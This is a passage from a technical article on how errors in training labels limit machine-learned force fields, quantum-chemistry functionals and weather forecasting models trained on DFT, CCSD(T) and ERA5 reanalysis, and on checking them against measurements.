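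Much more training data made the simulations stable but did not make them accurate enough. UMA and MACE-OMAT, a version of MACE trained on a far larger data set, completed all their simulations of the 75 minerals at extreme conditions, with density errors of 5.34% and 6.89%. UMA was among the worst on stiffness, with average errors of 79.2% for Young's modulus (resistance to stretching) and 77.3% for the shear modulus.

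### Where the errors come from

These errors could have come from DFT, from a poor fit to the DFT labels, or from a lack of training examples like the test cases. Mannan and colleagues' comparison of ten minerals helps separate the first of these from the other two, because it gives the measured density, the DFT density and the densities from four force fields. Here are four of the ten minerals, with errors relative to the measurements:

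| Mineral | DFT | MACE | SevenNet | MatterSim | Orb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz | −0.6% | −7.1% | −7.5% | −9.3% | −8.6% |
| Tungsten | −0.5% | −3.0% | −3.1% | −3.0% | −2.5% |
| Pyrite | −3.5% | −1.5% | −2.4% | −2.2% | −4.9% |
| Cinnabar | −9.7% | −13.5% | −25.2% | −21.3% | −15.9% |

Across the ten, densities were off by an average of 2.5% for DFT and 5.2% for the force fields. Almost all the force-field densities were too low. With signs included, the average error was −2.2% for DFT and −5.2% for the force fields, a difference of 3.0 percentage points. By this measure, DFT's own error accounts for about two-fifths of the force fields' shortfall.

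That split is only approximate because the DFT calculations were for crystals at absolute zero and the force-field simulations were at room temperature. Crystals usually expand as they warm, and minerals typically gain about 1% in volume over this range. DFT would therefore probably give lower densities at room temperature, which would raise its share of the shortfall to perhaps three-fifths. Ten minerals are also a small sample, and cinnabar has a large effect on the averages. Without it, the average shortfalls are 1.3% for DFT and 3.7% for the force fields.

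For some minerals, the force fields clearly added errors of their own. Tungsten expands very little between absolute zero and room temperature, so temperature can't explain why the force fields predict a density about 2.5% lower than DFT does. For quartz, the force-field errors were more than ten times the DFT error. Quartz contains only silicon and oxygen, but a shortage of oxygen compounds in the training data probably doesn't explain the errors, because the force fields generally predict the lengths of bonds to oxygen well.

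Missing training data does matter elsewhere. Mannan and colleagues found that bond lengths were usually more accurate for pairs of elements that appear often in MPtrj, and no rare pair had a low error. Some common pairs also had large errors. One reason may be that the Materials Project applies a correction called Hubbard U to eight metals only when oxygen or fluorine is present. The labels for those metals come from two slightly different simulators, and the force field has to join their incompatible energies smoothly. More data produced with the same rule wouldn't remove that error.

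MatterSim offers some evidence about missing conditions. Its developers trained it on structures at temperatures up to 5,000 K and pressures up to 1,000 gigapascals, but its average density error on the ten minerals was 5.7%, slightly worse than MACE's 4.6%. Its elastic constants were the most accurate of the six models. This evidence is only suggestive because the models differ in design as well as data.

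The stiffness results are harder to interpret. MACE's shear modulus was closer to the measurement than DFT's for six of ten materials. For cobalt, the measured value is 84 gigapascals, DFT gives 127, and MACE gives 94. Scored against DFT, MACE would be 33 gigapascals too low, although it is only 10 above the measured value. There is no reason to think that MACE captures something about cobalt that DFT misses. Its training data contained energies and forces but no shear moduli, so its own error could easily have offset DFT's by chance.

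Calcite had the opposite pattern. DFT gave 37 gigapascals against a measured 38, but MACE, SevenNet, MatterSim and UMA gave between 88 and 109. The test itself may explain part of this gap. After each deformation of 0.01%, the program let the atoms settle, but it stopped once the largest force was below 0.05 electronvolts per ångström. Such a small deformation usually produces smaller forces than that, so the atoms may not have moved at all. A crystal whose atoms can't adjust will seem too stiff, and calcite contains rigid groups of atoms that would normally shift or rotate. If the atoms didn't move, some of the stiffness errors are poor evidence of the force fields' accuracy.

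A better way to separate the causes would be to run DFT molecular dynamics on the same minerals, with the functional used in training and at the temperature of the measurements. The difference between DFT and the measurements would be mainly DFT error, and the difference between the force field and DFT would be the force field's own error. One could then add DFT labels for the minerals where the force field failed and retrain it. If its error relative to DFT decreased, it had lacked relevant examples. If not, the problem would be its design or training method.

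Simulating 1,500 minerals for 100,000 steps each would take 150 million DFT calculations, comparable to producing one of the largest training sets. A version that needs much less computation would use the force field to relax each crystal at absolute zero and compare the result with the existing DFT structure. Mannan and colleagues partially attempted the full calculation in their comparison of ten minerals, and they say that a systematic benchmark of the gap between DFT and experiment is still needed.

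### More accurate labels

Replacing DFT with a more accurate method would remove some of the label error but require far more computation. The usual choice for molecules is coupled cluster theory. It starts with each electron moving in the average field of the others, then adds corrections for electrons that change their states together, which lets them stay farther apart. The standard version, CCSD(T), treats changes by one electron (S, for singles) and two electrons (D, for doubles) in detail. The (T) is a faster, approximate treatment of simultaneous changes by three electrons (triples).

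CCSD(T) reaches chemical accuracy for most small molecules, and many chemists call it the "gold standard". Its computing time grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long. Chemists can reduce this time by ignoring or simplifying interactions between distant electrons, but this adds error.

Diffusion Monte Carlo moves many random samples of the electrons' positions according to a rule that gradually removes everything except the lowest-energy state. It needs as input the boundaries where the wavefunction, the full quantum description of the electrons, changes sign. These boundaries usually come from a calculation that takes less computing, and any mistake in them causes a "fixed-node" error that more samples can't remove.

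Coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo make different approximations, so their close agreement on small molecules is good evidence for both. *Interactions between large molecules pose a puzzle for reference quantum mechanical methods* (Al-Hamdani, Nagy and colleagues, 2021) reported that the two methods sometimes disagree on large molecules.

The preprint *Interactions between Large Molecules* (2020) reports calculations of how strongly molecules bind to each other in eight complexes of 48 to 132 atoms. The calculations took about 1.7 million processor-core hours, or seven years on a 28-core machine. After allowing for their stated uncertainties, the methods agreed to within 0.5 kcal/mol on five complexes. They disagreed on the other three, where CCSD(T) always gave the stronger binding.

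The largest disagreement was for a buckyball, a cage of 60 carbon atoms, inside a ring-shaped molecule. CCSD(T) gave a binding energy of −41.7 kcal/mol and diffusion Monte Carlo gave −31.1. In the published version, the gap was still 7.6 kcal/mol after the uncertainties were subtracted. An error of that size would change a predicted binding constant at room temperature by a factor of several hundred thousand.

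The complexes on which the methods disagreed contain large flat or curved sheets of carbon, whose electrons shift easily in response to nearby charges. Chemists call such molecules highly polarizable. Size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since the methods agreed on a pair of long chain molecules with 112 atoms in total.

The disagreement also affects which version of DFT looks more accurate. Al-Hamdani and colleagues tried two versions with different corrections for the weak attraction between molecules. One, DFT+MBD, closely matched diffusion Monte Carlo, while the other, DFT+D4, matched CCSD(T). A chemist with only one of the expensive methods would have confidently chosen whichever version matched it. Experiments couldn't easily settle the disagreement, because binding energies estimated from measurements on similar complexes are uncertain by as much as a few kcal/mol.

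### Explaining the disagreement

*Understanding Discrepancies of Wavefunction Theories for Large Molecules* (Schäfer, Irmler and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the gap to the (T) in CCSD(T). The team first repeated the calculation for two coronene molecules, flat sheets of seven carbon rings, without simplifying the interactions between distant electrons. The result barely changed, so that simplification hadn't caused the gap. The (T) estimate was an obvious candidate because it contributed about 8 of the 21 kcal/mol.

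When one electron moves, the others rearrange and partly cancel its effect, which physicists call screening. The (T) estimate leaves out a term that accounts for some of this screening. The term is small in small molecules, but leaving it out makes the computed attraction too strong in highly polarizable ones. Schäfer and colleagues include the term in a method they call CCSD(cT). Figures below are in kcal/mol, and more negative values mean stronger binding.

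| Complex | Atoms | CCSD(T) | CCSD(cT) | Diffusion Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coronene molecules | 72 | −20.6 ± 0.6 | −19.3 ± 0.5 | −18.1 ± 0.8 |
| DNA base pair on a carbon sheet | 101 | −28.7 ± 1.0 | −26.7 ± 1.1 (estimate) | −24.2 ± 1.3 |
| Buckyball in a ring | 132 | −41.7 ± 1.7 | −35.6 ± 2.0 (estimate) | −31.1 ± 1.4 |

The new values are closer to diffusion Monte Carlo in every case. The two largest complexes were too big for a full CCSD(cT) calculation, so Schäfer and colleagues estimated their values from a trend in smaller ones. For the buckyball, the central values still differ by 4.5 kcal/mol, and the gap shrinks to about 1 kcal/mol only after allowing for the wide uncertainties. The preprint had called (T) the source of the discrepancies, but Schäfer and colleagues changed this to the "main source" in the published version, *Understanding discrepancies in noncovalent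 interaction energies from wavefunction theories for large molecules* (2025).

They also give a reason why CCSD(T) could do so well on small molecules and fail on these. The method leaves out simultaneous changes by four electrons, which would usually strengthen the binding slightly. It also estimates the contribution from three-electron changes, the (T) in its name, and this estimate makes the binding slightly too strong. In small complexes, (T) overestimates that contribution by about 10%, which roughly makes up for what is missing. In large polarizable complexes, the overestimate grows to 20–30% and the errors no longer cancel, which a long record of success on small molecules would not have revealed.

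Other results, however, favor CCSD(T). *Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems* (2026) extrapolates from how binding grows along series of increasingly large molecules, much as *Another Angle on Benchmarking Noncovalent Interactions* does. For the two coronene molecules, it reports that a more complete coupled cluster method, with full triples and an estimate of quadruples, differs from CCSD(T) by at most 3.5%. The gap to diffusion Monte Carlo is 12%. If that is right, CCSD(T) was nearly correct and most of the error is in diffusion Monte Carlo.

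Each method may be wrong for different systems. *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo* (2025) attributes the gap in hydrogen-bonded systems mainly to the fixed-node error in diffusion Monte Carlo and recommends coupled cluster as the reference for those systems. *Brueckner Orbitals in Local Pair Natural Orbital Coupled-Cluster Theory* (2026) still calls the disagreement over the carbon complexes an "ongoing controversy". Schäfer and colleagues' explanation is physically plausible, but anyone using CCSD(T) to label large polarizable complexes should allow for an error of several kcal/mol.

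### Learning a better functional

Most molecules of practical interest are too large for CCSD(T), so one approach is to use its labels on small molecules to improve DFT itself. Luise and colleagues at Microsoft did this with Skala, a functional that contains a neural network. It calculates

E_xc = −c × ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) f dr.

Here c is a known constant, ρ↑ and ρ↓ are the densities of electrons with opposite spins, and the integral sums over every point in space. The rest of the formula is a standard simple approximation, and the network supplies the factor f that corrects it. At each point the network takes the same inputs as a meta-GGA, but it also exchanges information between points. It has only about 385,000 parameters.

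Luise and colleagues trained Skala on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them at CCSD(T) accuracy. In the first stage, they calculated its energies from electron densities they had already computed with B3LYP. In use, Skala has to find its own densities, so they then trained it briefly on those. Throughout this second stage, they compared its dipole moments, which depend on how charge is spread over a molecule, with accurate values. The densities improved along with the energies, which is evidence that Skala had not learned to offset one error with another.

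On GMTKN55, a collection of 55 chemistry tests, Skala's weighted average error was 2.80 kcal/mol. ωB97M-V, the best established functional in the comparison, had an error of 3.23, and revPBE had 8.35. Skala was the most accurate functional on 32 of the 55 tests. On a graphics processor, the time for its exchange-correlation calculation was within 30% of r²SCAN's, while hybrids took 3 to 6 times as long as Skala. Reported errors for some other machine-learned functionals are as low as 2.47 kcal/mol, but their training data included parts of GMTKN55. Luise and colleagues removed molecules with more than two atoms from Skala's training data if they matched molecules in GMTKN55.

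Skala was less accurate on molecules further from its training data. Luise and colleagues tested it on the energy needed to split 200 small molecules into atoms, using labels from a method more accurate than CCSD(T). Skala's average error was 0.92 kcal/mol on the 183 molecules for which CCSD(T) is reliable and the training set had similar examples. The average over all 200 was 1.23 kcal/mol, which implies an average of about 4.6 on the other 17. In those molecules, no single arrangement of the electrons dominates, so CCSD(T) can't label them reliably, and the main training set left them out.

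Skala also had an average error of 8.2 kcal/mol on the relative energies of different cages of 60 carbon atoms, compared with 2.4 for B3LYP. So its training helped with many new molecules, but not with every kind of harder molecule. On bond lengths, where the reference values were based on measurements, Skala was about as good as the best older functionals, with an average error of 0.008 ångströms for light atoms and 0.009 for heavy ones. Most of its advantage is in energies, where the reference values were calculated rather than measured.

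Luise and colleagues suggest using a learned functional to label larger molecules, then training force fields on those labels. That would carry some of the accuracy of CCSD(T) to systems too large to run it on. The result would be particularly hard to check for the large carbon complexes, because their binding comes largely from dispersion, the weak attraction between electrons that shift in response to each other, and the best methods disagree about it. Skala doesn't yet learn dispersion and relies on a fixed formula called D3. Luise and colleagues have only begun to extend Skala to transition metals. Other developers have made it available for solids (*Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K*, 2026), but its accuracy on molecules doesn't guarantee the same for crystals.

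### Correcting DFT and fitting to measurements

A simpler approach keeps an existing functional and trains a separate model to predict its error:

corrected energy = DFT energy + Δ(structure).

Chemists call this delta-learning. They calculate both the DFT and CCSD(T) energies for some small molecules and train Δ on the difference. The difference is much smaller than the energy itself and often changes more smoothly from one molecule to the next, so the model may need fewer CCSD(T) labels. Chemists still have to run DFT for every new molecule, which limits the speed.

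Delta-learning has the same form as Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term, except that the data usually come from a better simulator instead of measurements. It therefore inherits any error in CCSD(T) and, like the discrepancy term, has difficulty with cases unlike those in the training data.

The correction also has to depend on the structure. The DFT densities of the ten minerals were 2.2% too low on average. Adding 2.2 percentage points to each reduces the average size of the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%, even though the correction was chosen using the same ten minerals. It improves cinnabar, graphite and pyrite but makes quartz, tungsten and cuprite worse. To do better, the model would have to learn why the DFT error is small for quartz and large for cinnabar, and ten examples are far too few for that.

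Training on measurements avoids relying on a better simulator, but nobody can measure the energy or forces for a single arrangement of atoms in a solid. Experiments measure properties such as density or stiffness, which are averages over a huge number of arrangements. A force field can be trained on these averages if the training procedure can compute how they change with the force field's parameters.

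Molecular dynamics makes this possible because, at a fixed temperature and volume, an arrangement x with energy E(x) appears with a probability proportional to exp(−E(x)/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose someone has simulated a material with one version of a force field and then changes the parameters slightly, so that the energies become E′(x). They can estimate the new average by giving each stored arrangement a weight proportional to

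exp(−(E′(x) − E(x))/kT).

Arrangements get less weight if their energy has risen and more if it has fallen. The procedure can then adjust the parameters until the weighted average matches the measurement, without a new simulation after each adjustment. Once the energies have changed a lot, a few arrangements carry nearly all the weight, and a new simulation is needed.

A measured average says much less than a set of DFT forces. Near its natural volume V₀, a crystal's energy at volume V is roughly

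E = E₀ + ½K(V − V₀)².

A density measurement determines V₀ but not K, which sets how strongly the crystal resists compression. Two force fields could match the measured density exactly and still differ by a factor of two in stiffness. Mannan and colleagues recommend training on energies, forces and measured properties together, so that DFT supplies the detail and experiments correct some of its bias. They tested only force fields trained on DFT labels, so their results don't show how well the combined training would work. It would also require holding out some measured materials and properties for testing, because a force field fitted to the density of quartz could match that density and still make wrong predictions for other minerals.

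## Weather: what forecasting models are trained on

Chemists can train a force field on computed energies, which contain the simulator's errors, or on measurements, which give only averages. Meteorologists mostly train forecasting models on labels called analyses, which combine a simulation with measurements. Weather services make an analysis by correcting a short forecast with observations. Where there were few observations, more of the simulator's errors remain in the label.

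### Correcting a forecast with observations

A weather simulator needs a starting temperature, wind and humidity for every cell of its grid, and most cells contain no instruments. Forecasters get a first estimate from the previous forecast, which has a value for every cell. They then adjust this estimate towards the latest observations. Meteorologists call this data assimilation.

Suppose the forecast for a town is 12°C and a thermometer there reads 14°C. Forecasts for the town are typically wrong by 1 degree. The thermometer is more accurate, but it measures one spot rather than the whole cell, so its typical error is 0.5 degrees. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the best estimate is

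analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), with K = f² / (f² + o²),

where f and o are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. Here K = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the analysis is 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 13.6°C. Its typical error is 0.45 degrees, slightly smaller than the thermometer's and less than half the forecast's.

A nearby village has no thermometer, but when the forecast is too cold for the town, it is often too cold for the village as well. If the correlation between the two errors is 0.5, the best correction for the village is 0.8 degrees, half the town's. The typical error there falls only from 1 degree to 0.89 degrees. On a distant island where forecast errors are uncorrelated with the town's, the correction is zero and the analysis is the same as the forecast.

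The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this for the whole globe. Its method, 4D-Var, searches for the atmospheric state that best fits both the previous forecast and all the observations in a 12-hour window. According to *GraphDOP* (2024), a paper by ECMWF researchers, each cycle uses over 20 million observations. But the grid has roughly 860 million cells (each about 9 km wide, across 137 levels), or about 43 for every observation, and each cell needs values for several variables.

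Many observations are also indirect. An infrared satellite instrument measures radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere, which depends on temperature, humidity and cloud at many heights. To use these measurements, 4D-Var calculates what the instrument would have measured if the forecast were right, then adjusts the forecast to reduce the difference from the actual measurement. The simulator's physics therefore affects the analysis even where satellites provide plenty of data.

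### What ERA5 contains

A reanalysis applies the same procedure to decades of past observations, one time window at a time. ECMWF's ERA5 has hourly values from 1940 onwards on a grid of about 30 km. ECMWF made all of it with a single 2016 version of its forecasting system, so changes in the simulator can't be mistaken for changes in the weather, although changes in the observations still can.

ERA5 therefore mixes simulation and measurement. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) use it as ground truth in *WeatherBench 2*, a benchmark for weather models, but call it "a model simulation" that is closer to the truth for some variables than for others. Simulation contributes more over remote oceans than over Europe, and more in 1950 than today. Developers often train only on data from 1979 onwards because very few satellite observations exist from before 1980.

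*Learning from nature* (2025), another ECMWF study, explains that the physical model's relationships between variables fill the gaps between sparse observations, and that models trained on the resulting data learn those relationships. This helps when the relationships are right, but a learned model also picks up any that are wrong, because it cannot distinguish them from the parts of ERA5 that come from measurements.

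### How a model can beat the forecasts but not the labels

A model trained on ERA5 usually takes one or two recent states of the atmosphere as input and learns to predict the state a few hours later. Observations have corrected each state in the training data, so the model learns how one corrected state changes into the next, which can differ from what the simulator would have predicted. The training data doesn't include the simulator's five-day forecasts.

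Suppose the simulator adds 0.2 degrees of false warming every 12 hours, while the true temperature stays the same. After each 12-hour forecast, observations correct a fraction K of the total error. The analysis error settles at the level where each correction removes 0.2 degrees. Suppose also that a learned model perfectly reproduces the change from one analysis to the next.

| Observations | K | Error in the analysis | Simulator's error after 5 days | Learned model's error after 5 days |
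|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2.05 | 0.05 |
| Few | 0.2 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 0.80 |

The simulator adds 0.2 degrees of false warming ten times in five days, or 2 degrees in total. The learned model adds none, because consecutive analyses contain the same error, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Its error is 2 degrees smaller than the simulator's in both rows, but never smaller than the error in its labels. This improvement comes from the observations, whereas Koehler and Thuerey's emulators beat their solver with no outside data, mostly because their structure happened to suit the equation.

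Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023), in *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*, tested this on real forecasts. ECMWF has run ten-day forecasts that start from ERA5 and use the same 2016 simulator that produced ERA5. Pangu-Weather, a model trained on ERA5, had smaller errors than these forecasts beyond day 3, and matched the newer, higher-resolution simulator ECMWF then used. The comparison covered temperature and pressure patterns above the Northern Hemisphere in winter 2022–23.

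Pangu-Weather started from a newer analysis, but in a separate test this advantage lasted only until about day 4. Smoothing can also reduce squared error, and Pangu-Weather's forecasts were visibly smoother in small details, although their overall variability was close to that of the simulator's forecasts. Its average error also drifted as the forecast went on, which would not happen with the perfect model in the example.

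The model *GraphCast* (2022) also learned from reanalysis and beat the best operational single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 targets. In principle, such models can average out some of the random errors in ERA5, as any model trained on squared error can. But they must start each forecast from an analysis that contains errors, and these grow because the atmosphere is chaotic.

### Where ERA5 is least accurate

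Precipitation is probably ERA5's best-known weakness. Its rainfall values come from the short forecasts, which use approximate formulas for clouds smaller than a grid cell. Rasp and colleagues note that these values sometimes differ greatly from rain-gauge measurements, and advise caution with rainfall scores based on them.

A learned model can make the simulator's rainfall errors worse. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) report in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* that the trial version of AIFS forecast light rain too often. ECMWF's simulator does this too, but to a much lesser degree. The developers largely corrected the excess by adding a final step that turns negative rainfall into zero, so much of it came from the model's design rather than its labels.

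The choice of analysis noticeably affects forecast scores near the ground. In *HealDA*, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) score ECMWF's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, against both ERA5 and ECMWF's newer operational analysis. The one-day error for temperature 2 metres above the ground is 0.41 degrees against ERA5 and 0.30 degrees against the operational analysis, a drop of 27%. For pressure patterns about 5.5 km up, the drop is only 12%. Some of the difference is because the forecasts share the operational analysis's errors, but Gupta and colleagues report that the operational analysis also agrees better with observations, particularly near the surface.

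Mountains and coasts cause a different problem. Each ERA5 cell has a single ground height for an area almost 30 km across. Air typically cools by about 6.5 degrees per kilometre of height, so if a valley town lies 600 metres below the cell's average height, the cell's temperature will be about 4 degrees too low for the town, even if it is right as an average for the cell. A cell that is half sea and half land has a similar problem, because land and sea warm at different rates. Whether this counts as label error depends on whether the label is meant to represent the cell's average or the temperature in the town.

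Storms lose strength in the same way. If a hurricane's strongest winds average 60 metres per second across half a cell, and winds in the other half average 30, the cell's average is 45. A model trained on such labels will learn to forecast weaker hurricanes than the real ones. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather poorly predicted the intensity of tropical cyclones. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *WeatherNext 3* that a model trained only on analyses inherits their biases. Google's latest model therefore also trains on records of cyclones' pressure and wind.

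Even so, ERA5 remains the standard reference. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare eight learned models of weather and climate from six groups. The groups could train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Each model then simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024, given the observed sea surface temperatures, and the organisers scored the results against ERA5. They acknowledge that observations poorly constrain ERA5's precipitation and some of its climate trends.

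The learned models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional physics-based model, although some underestimated the warming trend. The comparison favours the learned models wherever ERA5 is wrong because, unlike the conventional model, they were trained on its errors. Henn and colleagues also asked for simulations with the sea surface 2 and 4 degrees warmer. ERA5 has no labels for those conditions, and the models' predictions diverged.

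### Fine-tuning on the operational analysis

ERA5 isn't available quickly enough to start today's forecast, so forecasters use ECMWF's operational analysis. It comes from a newer version of the simulator and a finer grid of 9 km, but its midnight state uses observations from only up to three hours later, compared with up to nine hours for ERA5. GraphCast's developers found that forecast errors differed by up to 5% depending on whether the ERA5 starting states used the longer or shorter cutoff.

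In daily use, a model trained only on ERA5 therefore receives inputs that differ slightly from its training data. Pangu-Weather performed well on these inputs, but Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggested fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further on new data. The model would then adapt to the operational inputs and learn from more accurate labels.

Training on the operational analysis alone is less attractive because ECMWF updates its simulator about once or twice a year. Each update changes the labels slightly, so only a few years of analyses resemble those from the current version. Moldovan and colleagues first trained AIFS on ERA5 from 1979 to 2022 for 260,000 steps, then on operational analyses from 2016 to 2022 for about 7,900 steps. In the second stage, AIFS learned to run on its own output for up to three days. An earlier version began this stage with ERA5, but using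 only operational analyses took less computation and gave better forecasts. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which forecasts several weeks ahead, also combines ERA5 with operational analyses.

After fine-tuning, the labels still come from a simulator, though a newer one. WeatherNext 3's labels depend on the simulator even more for some hours of the day. The model predicts many variables every hour, but ECMWF produces an operational analysis only every six hours. For the hours in between, Rasp and colleagues used ECMWF's forecasts from one to five hours ahead as labels, and no later observations had corrected these forecasts.

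### Taking the simulator out of the labels

GraphDOP, an experimental ECMWF model, trains on observations alone. It takes 12 hours of measurements from satellites, weather stations, balloons and other instruments, and learns to predict the next 12 hours of measurements. Training compares each prediction directly with the measurement, with no analysis in between. The first version's training data covers 2004 to 2021.

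GraphDOP's developers also tried to keep simulator output from entering the training data indirectly. For example, they left out wind estimates based on cloud movement, because working out the clouds' height usually requires a physics model. They made one exception by using ERA5 to discard some measurements that differed wildly from it, and they expect to remove this check later. The labels still contain instrument errors, and places where nobody took a measurement have no labels. GraphDOP can produce forecasts for those places, but nothing in training corrects them.

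Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, studied a forecasting model trained without a simulator. They calculated which inputs most affected its forecast of air pressure in Ireland as a storm arrived in November 2022. For a one-day forecast, the important humidity measurements lay slightly west of Ireland, where the storm was. For two- and three-day forecasts, they lay further west, around the weather systems from which the storm developed. This suggests that GraphDOP learned something about how storms move, rather than only superficial patterns, though the researchers describe their interpretation as partly speculative.

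Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-DOP*, compared GraphDOP with ECMWF's simulator on measurements from June 2022. North of the tropics, GraphDOP's short-range error for temperature near the ground was 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the simulator, and its error stayed lower until day 4. Higher up, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the simulator was better. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes a regional model from Microsoft that also learns only from observations, and reports results competitive with operational forecasts. So models can make useful forecasts without simulator labels, but those models haven't yet matched the best global forecasts several days ahead.

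Aardvark Weather and HealDA take observations as input instead of simulator output, but they still train on labels made with a simulator. Aardvark has one network that turns observations into a gridded analysis, a second that moves it forward in time, and a third that converts it into forecasts for weather stations. It was first trained on ERA5. HealDA does only the first step, turning 24 hours of observations into a global state on a grid of about 100 km, and is trained to match ERA5. Gupta and colleagues then passed that state to existing forecasting models such as FourCastNet3 (FCN3).

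The comparison uses each system's error relative to ERA5. "Height" is the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, and "temperature" is the temperature about 1.5 km up.

| System | Height, start (m) | Height, day 5 (m) | Temperature, start (°C) | Temperature, day 5 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aardvark | 6.3 | 46 | 0.94 | 2.2 |
| HealDA with FCN3 | 4.8 | 33 | 0.70 | 1.8 |
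| ECMWF ensemble | 2.7 | 29 | 0.71 | 1.6 |

HealDA is more accurate than Aardvark throughout, but the comparison is rough. Gupta and colleagues read Aardvark's errors off published graphs, which are for a different year and a coarser grid. Aardvark's figures are also for a single forecast, while the others are for the average of an ensemble, which usually has a smaller squared error. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, later turned Aardvark into an ensemble and reduced its error by 11% on average. The Aardvark ensemble was still 71% worse than ECMWF's at day 1 and 9–17% worse by day 10 on a score for whole ensembles.

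Surprisingly, HealDA's starting heights are almost twice as far from ERA5 as those in ECMWF's ensemble, even though HealDA was trained to reproduce ERA5 and the ensemble was not. HealDA's starting temperatures look as good as ECMWF's, but this is partly because its analyses are smoother. Gupta and colleagues found that HealDA had memorized large-scale weather patterns in its training data. Twenty years of ERA5 contain about 7,300 days, which is very few examples for learning the state of the whole atmosphere at once.

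Because of errors in HealDA's analysis, FCN3 forecasts that started from it stayed useful for up to about 18 hours less than forecasts that started from ERA5. Forecast errors then grew at about the same rate from either start, so a better analysis would remove most of the gap. Gupta and colleagues say that the quality of ERA5 largely limits how good HealDA can become, and that doing better than a physics-based analysis would require information from other sources.

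Measurements are one source of such information, but they are scarce in many of the places where ERA5 is least reliable. WeatherNext 3 learns to forecast temperature and humidity near the ground from about 20,000 weather stations, as well as ships and buoys. The denser station networks are mostly in Europe and North America. Rasp and colleagues noticed strong biases in places with few instruments, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They reduced these biases by adding 2,000 imaginary stations at random locations every hour and filling in their readings from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data. This didn't make the forecasts worse at real stations held out of training. But in the Andes and the Himalayas, many of the "station" labels are again simulator output, with few instruments nearby to check them.

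## Weather: checking forecasts against measurements

Weather measurements let people test a learned model without relying on the simulator used to make its labels. Most published tests still score forecasts against analyses, which are easy to use and have a value for every grid cell. Tests against measurements take more work, and they sometimes lead to the opposite conclusion about the same forecasts.

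### Turning station readings into a test

A tester must first collect measurements and discard the bad ones. *WeatherReal* (Jin, Weyn and colleagues, 2024) did this for a public database with more than 14,000 active weather stations. Some stations appeared several times under different identifiers, which would have given them extra weight in an average. The team merged entries with similar locations, heights and names if at least 70% of their simultaneous readings agreed.

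Automatic checks then remove readings beyond the world record, dew points higher than the air temperature, and instruments that report the same value for days. Other checks look for sudden jumps and for stations whose readings don't match those of nearby stations. A jump counts as an error only if nearby stations or a comparison with ERA5 also cast doubt on it, because real weather can change abruptly.

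Using ERA5 to check the measurements makes the test depend on the simulator again. In July 2023, the pressure at Zhanjiang in southern China fell to about 975 hectopascals as the storm Talim came ashore, roughly 10 below ERA5's value. The check marked this reading as an error, but the reading was right and the storm in ERA5 was too weak. Jin and colleagues added a rule that restores such readings at coastal stations if the pressure falls steadily beforehand and rises steadily afterwards. Without a rule like this, quality control can remove measurements that show a label is wrong.

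Next, the tester has to match a forecast for grid cells to a reading at one point. The simplest way is to take the nearest cell. Another is bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four surrounding grid points. Suppose the forecast is 20°C at the south-west point, 22°C at the south-east, 24°C at the north-west and 26°C at the north-east. For a station a quarter of the way east and halfway north, the southern pair gives 20.5°C and the northern pair gives 24.5°C. The forecast for the station is halfway between them, at 22.5°C.

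Higher in the atmosphere, testers compare forecasts with measurements from radiosondes, which are instruments that balloons carry. For a tropical cyclone, they find the storm's centre in the forecast and compare its position, pressure and winds with a record that meteorologists compile afterwards.

Interpolation can't restore detail that the grid never contained. On 26 July 2023, a station on the Greek island of Skyros measured 44.0°C, but ERA5's highest temperature there that day was 31.6°C. Much of the surrounding area is cooler sea. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would have been 12.4°C too low at the station. ERA5 also underestimates the difference between day and night temperatures at about 80% of stations worldwide, according to Jin and colleagues' figures for summer 2023.

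Differences between a station and its grid cell make every forecast look worse. Take two models whose forecasts of the cell average have typical errors of 1.0 and 1.5 degrees. If the station typically differs from the cell average by 2 degrees for unrelated reasons, their errors against the station will be

√(1.0² + 2²) = 2.24 and √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.50.

The better model still scores better, but its lead has shrunk from 33% to 11%, so telling two good models apart takes many station readings.

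Some differences between stations and cells are systematic. A valley station may be warmer than its cell nearly every day, and a model trained on station readings can learn this. Microsoft's MS-Point learns to correct forecasts from ECMWF and other sources in this way. In the table, Aurora is Microsoft's global learned model, and GFS is the American weather service's simulator. The figures are typical errors at stations in 2023, averaged over forecasts up to seven days ahead.

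| Forecast | Temperature (°C) | Wind speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Point | 2.26 | 1.75 |
| Aurora | 2.42 | 2.19 |
| ECMWF's simulator | 2.77 | 2.25 |
| GFS | 3.17 | 2.46 |

MS-Point has the smallest errors even though it uses an ECMWF forecast 12 hours older than the one in the table. Its correction resembles Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term, applied at places with many past measurements, where it works best. Aurora also beats the simulator, but Jin and colleagues point out that it started from an analysis with more observations than the simulator had, which may explain part of its lead in temperature.

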